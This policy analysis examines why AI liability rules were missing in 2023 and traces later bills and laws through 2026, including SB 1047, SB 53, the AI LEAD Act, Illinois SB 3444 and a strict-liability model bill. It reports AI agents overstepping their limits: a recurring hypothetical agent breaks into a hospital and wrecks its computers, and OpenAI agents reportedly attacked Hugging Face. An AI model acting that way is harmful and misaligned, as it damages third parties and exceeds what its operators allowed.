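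The EU has since dropped a liability rule in another area of law. A directive on human rights in companies' supply chains had required member states to let victims sue companies that broke their duties under it. This was one of the directive's most contested provisions, and the EU removed it in a 2026 revision (Rühl 2026, *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*). The provision was part of an adopted law, so better drafting would probably not have saved it. Supply chains are a different subject from AI, so the parallel shows only that European support for new liability rules had weakened by then.

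### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU did keep its law on defective products, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for products that are less safe than people are entitled to expect. It has had common rules on this since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes their aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers.

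The revised directive covers software, including AI, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they still control the product, for instance through updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also ends member states' power to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products.

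The EU did adopt a form of strict liability for companies that make AI, although it rejected strict liability for those that operate it. European governments accepted this new liability as part of an update to a familiar product liability law that also covers goods such as cars and toasters. This counts against a simple version of the political explanation, that they would not accept any new liability for AI companies. Victims still have to show that the product was defective or persuade a court to presume it. The Parliament's draft would not have required this for high-risk systems.

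The directive has limits that matter for AI. Only individuals can claim under it, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. The hospital could recover nothing for its ruined computers, though a patient whose condition worsened during the delay might have a claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, which might protect some developers that publish model weights. Manufacturers do not have to hold insurance, so a large enough disaster could leave most victims unpaid.

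Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised directive into national law. It applies only to products that companies put on the market after that date, so victims of most AI systems now in use still have to rely on the older rules. The 1985 directive was written for physical goods and, as the European Commission noted in 2022, did not cover damage from services or damage to business property.

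### Everyday accidents and catastrophic harm

The European proposals on liability for AI operators dealt with everyday accidents. The Commission illustrated the difficulties of proof with a cleaning robot that injures someone. To estimate the economic benefits of option 1, its researchers modelled the market for robot vacuum cleaners and expected total gains of €30 million to €54 million. Such examples were sensible in 2022 for a law that had to cover thousands of ordinary businesses, but a frontier model that helps someone make a pathogen raises different problems.

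In the earlier insurance example, full cover for a single developer cost $100 million a year. The Commission expected strict liability and compulsory insurance to raise premiums by at most €38 million a year for all AI operators in the EU combined, so it cannot have been considering risks as large as those in the example.

Making operators liable also works badly when someone misuses AI to cause a catastrophe, because the operator may be a terrorist. Option 2 would have applied only to businesses anyway, and the Commission relied mainly on product liability law to cover developers.

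The Commission's reasons for waiting were also weaker for frontier developers than for companies that operate robots. The AI Act's computing-power threshold for the most capable models was crude, but from December 2023 lawmakers could have used it in a liability law. The Commission hoped a lighter burden of proof would make strict liability unnecessary, but that does not help when a developer cannot pay for the harm. Waiting for accident data is reasonable for robots that bump into pedestrians, because those accidents will be small and frequent, but it is much riskier for frontier models, whose first accident could be a catastrophe.

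Nobody had proposed to European officials that frontier developers be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they never rejected the idea. The explanation that proposals were too immature therefore holds up well for catastrophic harm, even though work on AI liability was most advanced in the EU. It holds up much less well for everyday harms, because the Parliament had provided draft articles and the Commission had paid for several studies. The Commission's own papers suggest that politics was part of the reason there.

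## Whether liability was politically unsuitable in 2023

The European Commission doubted in 2022 that a stronger liability rule could pass, but it was thinking of everyday accidents. For the 2023 measures on advanced AI, the claim that liability was politically unsuitable could mean four different things:

- pledges, declarations and executive orders could not create liability
- the legislatures that could create it were unlikely to act
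- AI companies would have fought it
- voters did not want it

Whether a rule has powerful opponents and whether it can be put in an executive order or a statute are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A rule that nobody opposes may still be impossible to put in an executive order.

### What pledges, declarations and orders can do

Governments acted in 2023 mostly through instruments that cannot give anyone a right to sue. A summit declaration does not change the law of the countries that endorse it, and a company's promise to the White House does not normally give someone harmed by its AI a claim against the company. A US president can direct federal agencies and use powers that Congress has granted, but cannot rewrite state tort law.

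The clause at the end of President Biden's AI order disclaims "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity". Presidents end most executive orders with nearly identical words, so the clause is not evidence that anyone in the White House considered liability for AI and rejected it.

These limits explain why the measures did not impose strict liability, but not why they hardly mentioned liability at all, since governments often announce plans to change the law in documents that have no legal force. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, they agreed that states should "develop national law regarding liability and compensation for the victims of pollution". The governments at Bletchley could have written a similar sentence about AI, though 28 countries, including the United States and China, would have had to accept it.

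The Biden administration had recently done something similar for ordinary software. In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023, it promised to work with Congress on a law that would make companies liable for insecure software and protect those that followed good security practices. It also promised to explore federal support for insurance against catastrophic cyberattacks. The White House had therefore endorsed liability for software less than eight months before it left liability out of its AI order, although the strategy was not about advanced AI and gave nobody a right to sue.

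The order could also have required companies that sell frontier models to federal agencies to carry liability insurance, as some federal contractors already must. Even a modest requirement would have given insurers a reason to start assessing models. But it would have applied only to companies that wanted federal contracts, and courts might have blocked it, as they had already blocked Biden's attempt to make federal contractors require Covid-19 vaccination.

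President Biden could also have asked for a model state law on AI liability. In April 2021 he asked the Justice Department to write model legislation on taking guns from people whom a court considers dangerous, and the department published it two months later. A model law on AI liability would have left the decision to the states while giving them draft text, which every proposal of 2023 lacked. Asking for a study of liability and insurance would have been even easier.

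Even the companies' voluntary commitments could have included insurance. A company can promise to hold $100 million of cover as easily as it can promise to test its models, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The instruments of 2023 were unsuited to strict liability and near-miss damages, but they did not prevent governments from preparing for either.

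### Congress and the state legislatures

In the United States, new liability required a statute from Congress or a state legislature. For decades, business groups and most Republicans had wanted to limit damages in lawsuits, while trial lawyers and most Democrats had resisted. In 1996 President Clinton vetoed a bill to cap punitive damages in product liability cases. A proposal like Weil's, to make punitive damages far larger, would have reopened that dispute.

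Congress was also struggling to legislate on anything. Different parties controlled the two chambers in 2023, and the House had no Speaker for three weeks in October. At a Senate hearing on AI on 16 May, Senator Chris Coons complained that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law even though industry was asking for one (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 12 September, Senator John Kennedy said that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a sensible AI bill and would probably take baby steps. He suggested a bill requiring companies to tell consumers when a robot had produced what they were seeing, and who owned the robot.

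Gridlock was an obstacle to both liability and licensing, yet senators discussed licensing at length. The old party division over lawsuits was also weaker on AI. At the May hearing, Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by AI, including through class actions. He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He preferred this to a new agency because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. His office repeated the proposal in a press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity*, so he evidently did not think it would embarrass him as a Republican. But another Republican, Cruz, later blocked Hawley's bill on Section 230.

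Another Republican, Lindsey Graham, asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at that hearing whether people harmed by the company's tool could sue it. He pointed out that someone who buys a faulty ladder can sue its maker, but that there are also standards for making ladders. He then recommended an agency that could put a company out of business by taking away its licence. This was appealing because an agency can act before anyone is hurt, and losing a licence is about as bad for a developer as being bankrupted by a lawsuit.

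A single state could have acted without Congress, but in the states timing may have mattered as much as politics. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, weeks before most state legislatures began their 2023 sessions, and many of those sessions ended by early summer. Wiener announced SB 294 in September, too late for it to pass that year.

Gridlock in Washington cannot explain why Britain did not legislate on liability for frontier AI, because the British government had a secure majority in Parliament. Britain already had a liability law for one kind of AI, a 2018 act that makes insurers pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. On 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit began, the government introduced another bill on self-driving vehicles, and it could have legislated on frontier AI as well. In March it had said that it was too soon to decide,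 a reason that has more to do with limited knowledge than with conditions in Parliament.

### What companies and trade groups wanted

The clearest opposition to new liability came from trade groups. Shapiro (2023), whose association has more than 1,300 member companies, told the Senate's forum on privacy and liability in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro, President and CEO, Consumer Technology Association* that the law should "shield AI innovators from frivolous and unfounded lawsuits". He offered two 1990s laws as models, Section 230 and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects online platforms from some copyright claims under certain conditions. He warned that "novel burdens" on AI developers, or opportunistic lawsuits, could give China the lead.

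The association had published its own policy framework a month earlier. Under it, companies certified as following an accepted standard for managing AI risks would get a safe harbour, meaning some form of legal protection. They could certify themselves, whereas Ball's later proposal relies on outside auditors, which seems much safer.

Yet Shapiro thought product liability law was "well-suited" to AI and wanted policymakers to keep it up to date. He did not ask for complete immunity, and he opposed additions to the law more than the existing law. Nothing in his statement suggests that he would have called a suit over several hundred ruined hospital computers frivolous.

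Castro (2023), in *AI*, presented the views of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, to the forum. He accepted the economic case for liability but wanted liability to fall on operators, who put AI systems to use, rather than on the developers of the underlying models. He argued that an operator knows what its application is for, while a developer cannot foresee the risks of every application.

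Under that rule, the debt-collection firm in the hospital example would be liable, but not the developer. If the firm had only $500,000, the hospital would lose at least $3.5 million of its $4 million. Castro also asked Congress to extend Section 230 to some AI-generated content, such as search results that a model writes from other people's web pages. His proposals would have reduced frontier developers' liability.

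Ingis warned the same forum that liability must not have "a chilling effect on AI and innovation" (*Statement of Stu Ingis, Chairman of Venable LLP*, 2023). Ingis, a lawyer who builds industry coalitions, preferred codes of practice that companies write for themselves. He approved of the focus on risk management in Biden's order, the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, none of which imposed liability on developers.

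Companies that built AI systems were less hostile in public. In May, Altman asked the Senate to license the most capable models and require them to pass safety tests. When Senator Dick Durbin raised liability, Altman said that companies like his bore a lot of responsibility, but that users and the businesses building on OpenAI's models did too. He called a liability framework a "super important" question and offered to help answer it. He first told Graham that whether people could sue OpenAI was beyond his legal expertise. When Graham pressed him, he said yes and added that companies should have clear responsibility.

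Christina Montgomery of IBM took almost the opposite position from Altman's. She saw no need for a new agency but said IBM had long argued for making liability depend on reasonable care, which is roughly the negligence standard. IBM was therefore more comfortable with courts than with a new regulator.

At the September hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the Blumenthal-Hawley framework as a strong step in the right direction, even though it included private rights of action. He argued for licensing in some detail, but his opening statement mentioned the courts only in passing. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that those who make, sell or use AI products "are responsible for their conduct" and that existing laws already covered many uses. He also dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, a view that gives little reason to want special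 liability for it.

Kennedy gave the best measure of priorities in May, when he asked each of the three witnesses to name two or three reforms they would adopt if they were in charge:

| Witness | Reforms |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A licensing agency, safety standards for dangerous capabilities, independent audits |
| Gary Marcus, AI researcher and critic of the industry | Safety review before wide release, an agency to monitor AI afterwards, funding for safety research |
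| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Transparency, impact assessments, rules for the riskiest uses |

None of them chose liability. Even Marcus left it off his list, though he had told Graham a little earlier that he "absolutely" wanted companies to be liable when people were harmed. His omission suggests neglect more than opposition.

A cynical explanation is that the largest companies welcomed licensing because they could help write the rules and small rivals would struggle to comply. Marcus warned the senators about this. Liability offers large companies fewer such advantages, because rich defendants attract lawsuits. But Altman told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and leave room for start-ups and open-source projects. We cannot tell from testimony alone what he wanted privately.

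Opposition from trade groups probably had little effect on the texts of 2023. Shapiro, Castro and Ingis spoke on 8 November, after Biden had signed his order and governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. But lobbyists may have made the same points privately before then, and officials may have expected resistance without being told. Companies had the most power over the voluntary commitments, because the White House could include only promises they were willing to make.

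### Public opinion

The most quoted evidence on voters comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73% of voters thought AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create, and 11% thought they should not. The remaining 16% presumably had no opinion or did not answer. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online from 2 to 6 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points.

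The Center for AI Policy cited the result the next month when it urged Congress to adopt strict liability. It quoted the statement voters had supported as "AI companies should be liable for harms from technologies they create". People who want strict liability could agree with that, but so could people who think only careless companies should pay. The statement also doesn't mention drawbacks such as higher prices or slower progress. The poll is good evidence that voters did not want AI companies to be immune from lawsuits, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the law to change.

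AIPI also had a cause to promote, and wrote that it hoped to shape public opinion and use its polls to press politicians to act against extreme risks from AI. This does not make its figures wrong, but wording matters a great deal on a subject that few people have thought about. *What does the public think about AI*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), for example, cites two surveys in which the median answers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were 1% and 15%.

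People also readily agree with proposals that sound sensible. In the same month as the AIPI poll, researchers at Vanderbilt University found 81% support for a public cloud computing system for AI scientists (VPA, 2023), though hardly anyone can have had a settled view on the idea.

Even so, bias in the wording would have to be enormous to hide a majority against liability, and other rules for AI were similarly popular. The table compares the liability result with other results from 2023. The Ipsos and Data for Progress polls come from AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024.

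| Proposal | Pollster and month | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for AI companies | AIPI and YouGov, September | 73% | 11% |
| Licences or certificates for developers | Ipsos, April | 74% | 12% |
| Turning the White House commitments into law | Ipsos, July | 71% | 16% |
| A government organisation to audit AI | AIPI and YouGov, September | 64% | 14% |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | Data for Progress, September | 62% | 27% |

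The questions differed, so small gaps between these figures mean little. But liability was about as popular as licensing, and there is no sign that unpopularity with voters kept it out of the 2023 measures.

Voters did not care very much about AI. Fewer than 1% of Americans named it as the most important political issue in 2023, according to AI Impacts. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults in April, 71% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. AIPI itself admitted that voters cared less about AI than about other subjects. A senator who ignored the 73% would have lost few votes, while the companies that would have to pay had a strong reason to follow the details of a liability bill.

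Distrust of government might have helped win support for liability if anyone had campaigned on it. In an Ipsos poll in June, 72% of Americans did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, and 83% did not trust the companies to develop it responsibly. A lawsuit relies on neither, because a judge and jury decide it. Hawley made a similar appeal in May, but few others did.

### The belief that existing law was enough

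Liability may also have looked less urgent than testing because people could already sue. According to Gizmodo, when Hawley proposed letting people sue, Altman seemed puzzled and replied, "Can't people sue us?" He was largely right, and Shapiro and Dally also pointed to existing law.

People outside industry also held this view. In *Statement of Samir Jain*, Jain (2023), speaking for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Senate forum that Congress did not need to create liability rules "out of whole cloth". He said existing laws, such as those on fraud, defamation, discrimination and unfair trade practices, would still apply to AI. But he added that some of these laws might not suit AI, because companies could argue that they fell outside the categories the laws covered. He wanted Congress to review the law and update it where necessary.

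Senators Durbin and Graham thought Congress had made a mistake when it protected social media companies from lawsuits through Section 230, and they did not want to repeat it. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming this protection. If the aim was only to avoid another Section 230, Congress could achieve most of it by doing nothing. But no federal law required a company to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, so a busy official could reasonably have started with testing.

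The argument is much weaker for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer, a problem neither Shapiro nor Jain discussed. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, came closer in September when he told senators that audits and certificates were no substitute for "meaningful liability", but he too was thinking mainly of surveillance, discrimination and abuse of power.

### Which ideas survive when a policy window opens

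In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described why governments adopt some ideas and ignore others. Specialists develop and discuss ideas for years before politicians take an interest. Then a crisis or a change of political mood opens a policy window, a short period in which officials want to act. They have little time to invent anything, so they usually choose among existing ideas. Kingdon found that an idea is more likely to survive until a window opens if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and seems likely to win support from the public and elected officials.

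ChatGPT opened such a window. The table applies Kingdon's criteria to the proposals available in 2023, rating political support among voters and officials separately. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Proposal | Feasible | Fit with specialists' values | Cost | Voters | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Yes, companies already did it | Good | Low | Supportive | Supportive |
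| Licensing | Partly | Good | High, needs a new agency | Supportive | Divided |
| Strict liability for large harms | Mostly | Mixed | Low for government, uncertain for developers | Probably supportive | Few advocates |
| Compulsory insurance | For modest cover only | Mixed | Moderate | Unknown | Hardly any advocates |
| Near-miss damages | No | Poor | High for developers | Unknown | No known advocates |

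Values may have mattered more than the public debate suggests. Politicians mostly consulted engineers, scientists and company executives about dangerous AI, and these experts tend to think about safety in terms of tests and standards. At the May hearing they compared AI regulation with the approval of new drugs and the international inspection of nuclear facilities. Tort lawyers would have thought of other precedents, but the Senate discussed liability and catastrophe in separate forums with entirely different guests.

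Cost should have counted in liability's favour, because courts already exist, while a licensing agency would need money and scarce experts. Blumenthal, who supported licensing, warned at the May hearing that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" any new regulator that was short of either. A strict-liability rule limited to harms above $100 million would also have cost most of Shapiro's members nothing, since few of them could cause so much damage.

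Kingdon's account also makes the two explanations for liability's absence harder to separate. Feasibility is one of his criteria, so an idea becomes less attractive politically if its supporters have not worked it out properly. A senator is unlikely to try to persuade colleagues to support near-miss damages if nobody can explain how a jury would calculate them.

If opposition had been decisive in 2023, there should be liability provisions that officials wanted and had to drop. Cruz's objection is the clearest American example, but the bill he stopped was about online immunity and would have done little about catastrophic harm. Trade groups disliked new liability and might have defeated a serious bill, but no such bill for frontier developers was ready.

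Liability's poor fit with the available policy instruments explains more of its absence. Governments wanted results within months and mostly used instruments that could not change tort law, so they chose promises about testing and reporting. But they could have used the same instruments to commission a study, ask for a model law or promise to legislate, and the poor fit does not explain why they did none of these. The most likely reason is that liability for AI catastrophes was a low priority for almost everyone officials listened to, including people who favoured it.

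## Whether fuller proposals brought liability into law after 2023

If liability was missing in 2023 because the proposals were immature, it should have made progress once better ones existed. Weil, van der Merwe and colleagues, and Trout all published detailed work in 2024. After that, well-drafted bills should also have advanced further than vague ones, whichever party was in power.

If politics was the obstacle, good drafts should have stalled, or passed only after their sponsors removed liability. They should then have advanced when a scandal, an accident or an election changed what officials wanted, even with no better drafting.

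This is a rough test, because most bills fail, for many reasons, and better drafts sometimes coincided with new political pressure. But legislatures were at least willing to act on AI. In 2025, lawmakers introduced AI legislation in all 50 states, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

### California's SB 1047

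In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener followed up his intent bill of 2023, SB 294, with a full bill, SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with similar capabilities. Developers would have had to guard against three main kinds of disaster:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
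- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version of the bill. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could seek damages for the victims and an order to shut down or delete the model. The Attorney General could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, or up to 30% for later violations. Defendants would be jointly and severally liable, and courts could disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid paying. A new state office would draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people.

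For a model that cost $100 million to develop, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, a small amount compared with $500 million of damage. The bill did not require insurance, so a developer still had little reason to worry about damages beyond its assets. But the state could impose the penalty for an imminent threat that had not injured anyone, which neither Hanson's nor Weil's proposal covers.

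Wiener amended the bill several times. The final version required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and listed factors for courts to consider, such as how a developer's safety plan compared with those of similar companies. It dropped the new office and based most penalties on the cost of computing power. It let the Attorney General seek punitive damages, but only under California's usual rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud.

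The final version of SB 1047 would therefore have created a form of negligence claim that only the Attorney General could bring. It would still have settled whether developers have a duty of care over catastrophic misuse, because that duty extended to models that "materially enabled" a disaster caused by someone else. This question is broader than the one in the Florida shooting case, where OpenAI denies having a duty to warn about a user's crime.

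The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objections were that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He did not argue that developers should be free of liability.

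The bill's history gives each explanation some support. Wiener had only an outline in 2023, and both houses passed his proposal within a year of its publication, much as the immaturity explanation predicts. But Newsom then vetoed it after heavy lobbying. He gave the bill's design as his reason, yet a year later he signed a law that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to such thresholds was probably not decisive.

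### What California and New York enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another of Scott Wiener's bills, on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not give victims a right to sue for harm caused by a model, and it omits the duty of reasonable care and the damages that SB 1047 would have introduced.

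New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Neither version gave victims a right to sue.

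These two laws address catastrophic harm through disclosure and leave compensation to existing law. A hospital disabled by an AI agent would therefore benefit only indirectly. Its lawyers could compare the developer's published safety plan with what the developer actually did, which might help them prove negligence.

In both states, then, the frontier bill that became law was weaker than the one legislators had first passed. This favours the political explanation, but Wiener also gave up SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its rules for data centres, so liability may not have been Newsom's main concern.

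California did enact two smaller liability measures in October 2025. AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This could directly help the hospital, because neither the developer nor the debt-collection firm told the agent to break in. But the hospital must still prove negligence, and defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability. AB 316 clarifies liability for harm of any size, including catastrophes.

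The other measure, SB 243, lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break certain safety rules. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law creates new liability, but for everyday harm. Newsom was evidently willing to sign narrow liability rules.

### Strict liability in Rhode Island, Brazil and Congress

Some legislators tried to go further than negligence. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people other than a model's users. It would have applied when a model did something that would have been wrongful if a person had done it, and that the user neither intended nor could have foreseen. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Weil worked with lawmakers in Rhode Island and New York on bills to put more liability on developers.

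The Rhode Island rule fits the hospital's case well, because the hospital was not the user and the break-in would have been a crime if a person had done it. If the debt-collection firm could not have foreseen the break-in, the developer would owe the full $4 million however careful it had been. The bill would have done little about a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen, because that user would have intended the harm. It did not pass in the 2025 session.

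Brazil's 2023 AI bill contained a strict-liability clause. By the time the Senate passed the bill in December 2024, senators had replaced the clause with references to the country's consumer and civil codes, and with factors for deciding which kind of liability applies. The original wording was clear enough for a court to use, so its removal is hard to explain as the result of an underdeveloped proposal.

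U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The act would classify AI systems as products, settling a question that state courts had left open. Hawley compared AI with a defective toy car, noting that parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)).

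Leake & Andersson explain that the act would let victims sue over a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken warranty. A developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken "all possible care". A court could also infer a defect from an accident that normally happens only when there is one, much as under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine. The senators took some of this from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators.

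The act partly addresses the problem of judgment-proof developers by letting the victim recover from the business that deployed the system if the developer cannot pay or is beyond the court's reach. That might help the hospital if the debt-collection firm had enough money. After a catastrophe, though, the bill could fall on thousands of deploying businesses that had no practical way to test the model, and many of them would probably go bankrupt too. This rule would also deter the developer less than compulsory insurance would.

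The AI LEAD Act could apply to a catastrophe, but it was mainly meant to protect children. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* linked it to Senate testimony earlier that month from parents whose children had died after using chatbots. The act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm Steptoe (2026) tracks selected federal AI bills and listed only one as enacted by August 2026, a law on intimate images shared without consent.

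### Attempts to limit liability

Other bills would have reduced developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed protecting developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their tools. The developers would have had to publish technical information about their models. NBC News reported that the protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have given developers a defence in some injury cases if an approved private body had certified their models, an arrangement similar to Ball's. It did not become law that year.

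Illinois's SB 3444 was much more relevant to catastrophe. As Munis describes it, the bill would shield a frontier developer from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. The shield would apply even if a model had helped someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety plan and not have caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. The bill had no mechanism for enforcing the plan.

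This would create an odd incentive. Suppose a careless developer's agents wreck $4 million of equipment at each hospital they enter. If they enter 200 hospitals, the developer owes $800 million. If they enter 300, the damage is $1.2 billion and the developer owes nothing unless it was reckless.

SB 3444 would also remove the limited deterrence that existing law provides. In the earlier insurance example, a precaution that halves the risk of a $100 billion disaster saves the developer $10 million a year under strict liability. Under SB 3444 it would usually save nothing, so the developer would have no financial reason to spend even $1 million on it.

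OpenAI supported the bill and said it reduced serious risks while still getting AI to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Experts told Munis in April 2026 that the bill was unlikely to pass.

Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The bill would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. For catastrophes, it would rely on reporting and create no liability, so although Anthropic opposed a liability shield, it was not backing strict liability in Illinois.

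In 2023, Sam Altman told senators that people could sue OpenAI and that companies should have clear responsibility. Less than three years later, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill to limit suits over the largest disasters. Companies may have had little reason to lobby against catastrophic liability until somebody seriously proposed it.

Federal law could also limit liability under state law through preemption. Roll Call (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would displace state laws on model development for three years. The draft relied on transparency, audits, civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). Such a preemption clause might allow ordinary negligence suits but stop a state from imposing strict liability on developers.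 A savings clause like the one Arnold proposed in 2023 would reduce that risk.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 mentioned liability only as an item in a list. On 24 July 2026 the institute published a seven-page bill for state legislatures to adopt. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues that developers should face the same strict-liability rule as people who engage in other abnormally dangerous activities.

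The bill, which Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, sets out in full, would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. Judges would no longer have to decide whether the activity met either Restatement's test. A developer that had used more than 10^26 operations in training would be strictly liable for harm above any of these thresholds:

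- 100 deaths
- 500 people with substantial injuries or illness
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The deaths and injuries could come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. This settles whether to combine separate losses, which the Center for AI Policy left open in 2023. Property damage would also be totaled over twelve months. An agent that disabled 26 hospitals would cause only $104 million of damage, but the victims might still qualify if the hospitals counted as critical infrastructure.

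A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Complying with industry practice would not be a defense either. All frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, and could then divide the cost among themselves. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury, and no contract could take that right away or pass the cost to a customer.

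Deployers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt from this liability, though other laws would still apply to them. The AI LEAD Act takes almost the opposite approach, letting victims pursue the deployer if the developer is bankrupt.

The bill's treatment of published model weights is still a problem. It would make a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of publishing a model's weights, but its general rule for frontier models has no foreseeability requirement or time limit. If courts treated the clause on published weights as an exception to that rule, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing, which is the incentive Ramakrishnan warned about. A sentence confirming that the general rule still applies would fix this. The bill also uses the term "high-capability AI model" in several places without defining it,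 but a legislature's lawyers could easily correct that.

The larger omission is insurance. Tsalidis introduces the bill by warning of harm that no insurer can absorb, but the bill does not require developers to carry insurance or suggest a substitute such as a fund or Trout's fee. The developer with $20 billion of assets would therefore still skip the $30 million precaution. The bill would work better for a company with $131 billion, at least for disasters that cost less than that.

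The bill does not provide for punitive damages either. A state could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if critical infrastructure was involved. If an AI agent shut down a city's water supply for a few hours and caused little lasting damage, the state could in theory demand far more than the victims had lost. Such a penalty would be somewhat like a charge for a near miss, but the bill does not tie it to the catastrophe that might have followed.

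Even so, this bill has more of the marks of maturity than any proposal of 2023. It has a principle, an operative rule with thresholds, legal text and an established advocacy group behind it. From July 2026, a state legislature could have started work on strict liability for catastrophic harm without writing its own rule.

### Congress after the Hugging Face break-in

The institute published its bill three days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. More incidents followed, some at government websites.

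Most of the first bills were about regulation. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. In September, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), two House members proposed that NIST write standards for securing AI agents.

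The most detailed regulatory text was the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for yearly independent audits. The very largest would also need licensed private organisations, as Ball had suggested, to check that each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

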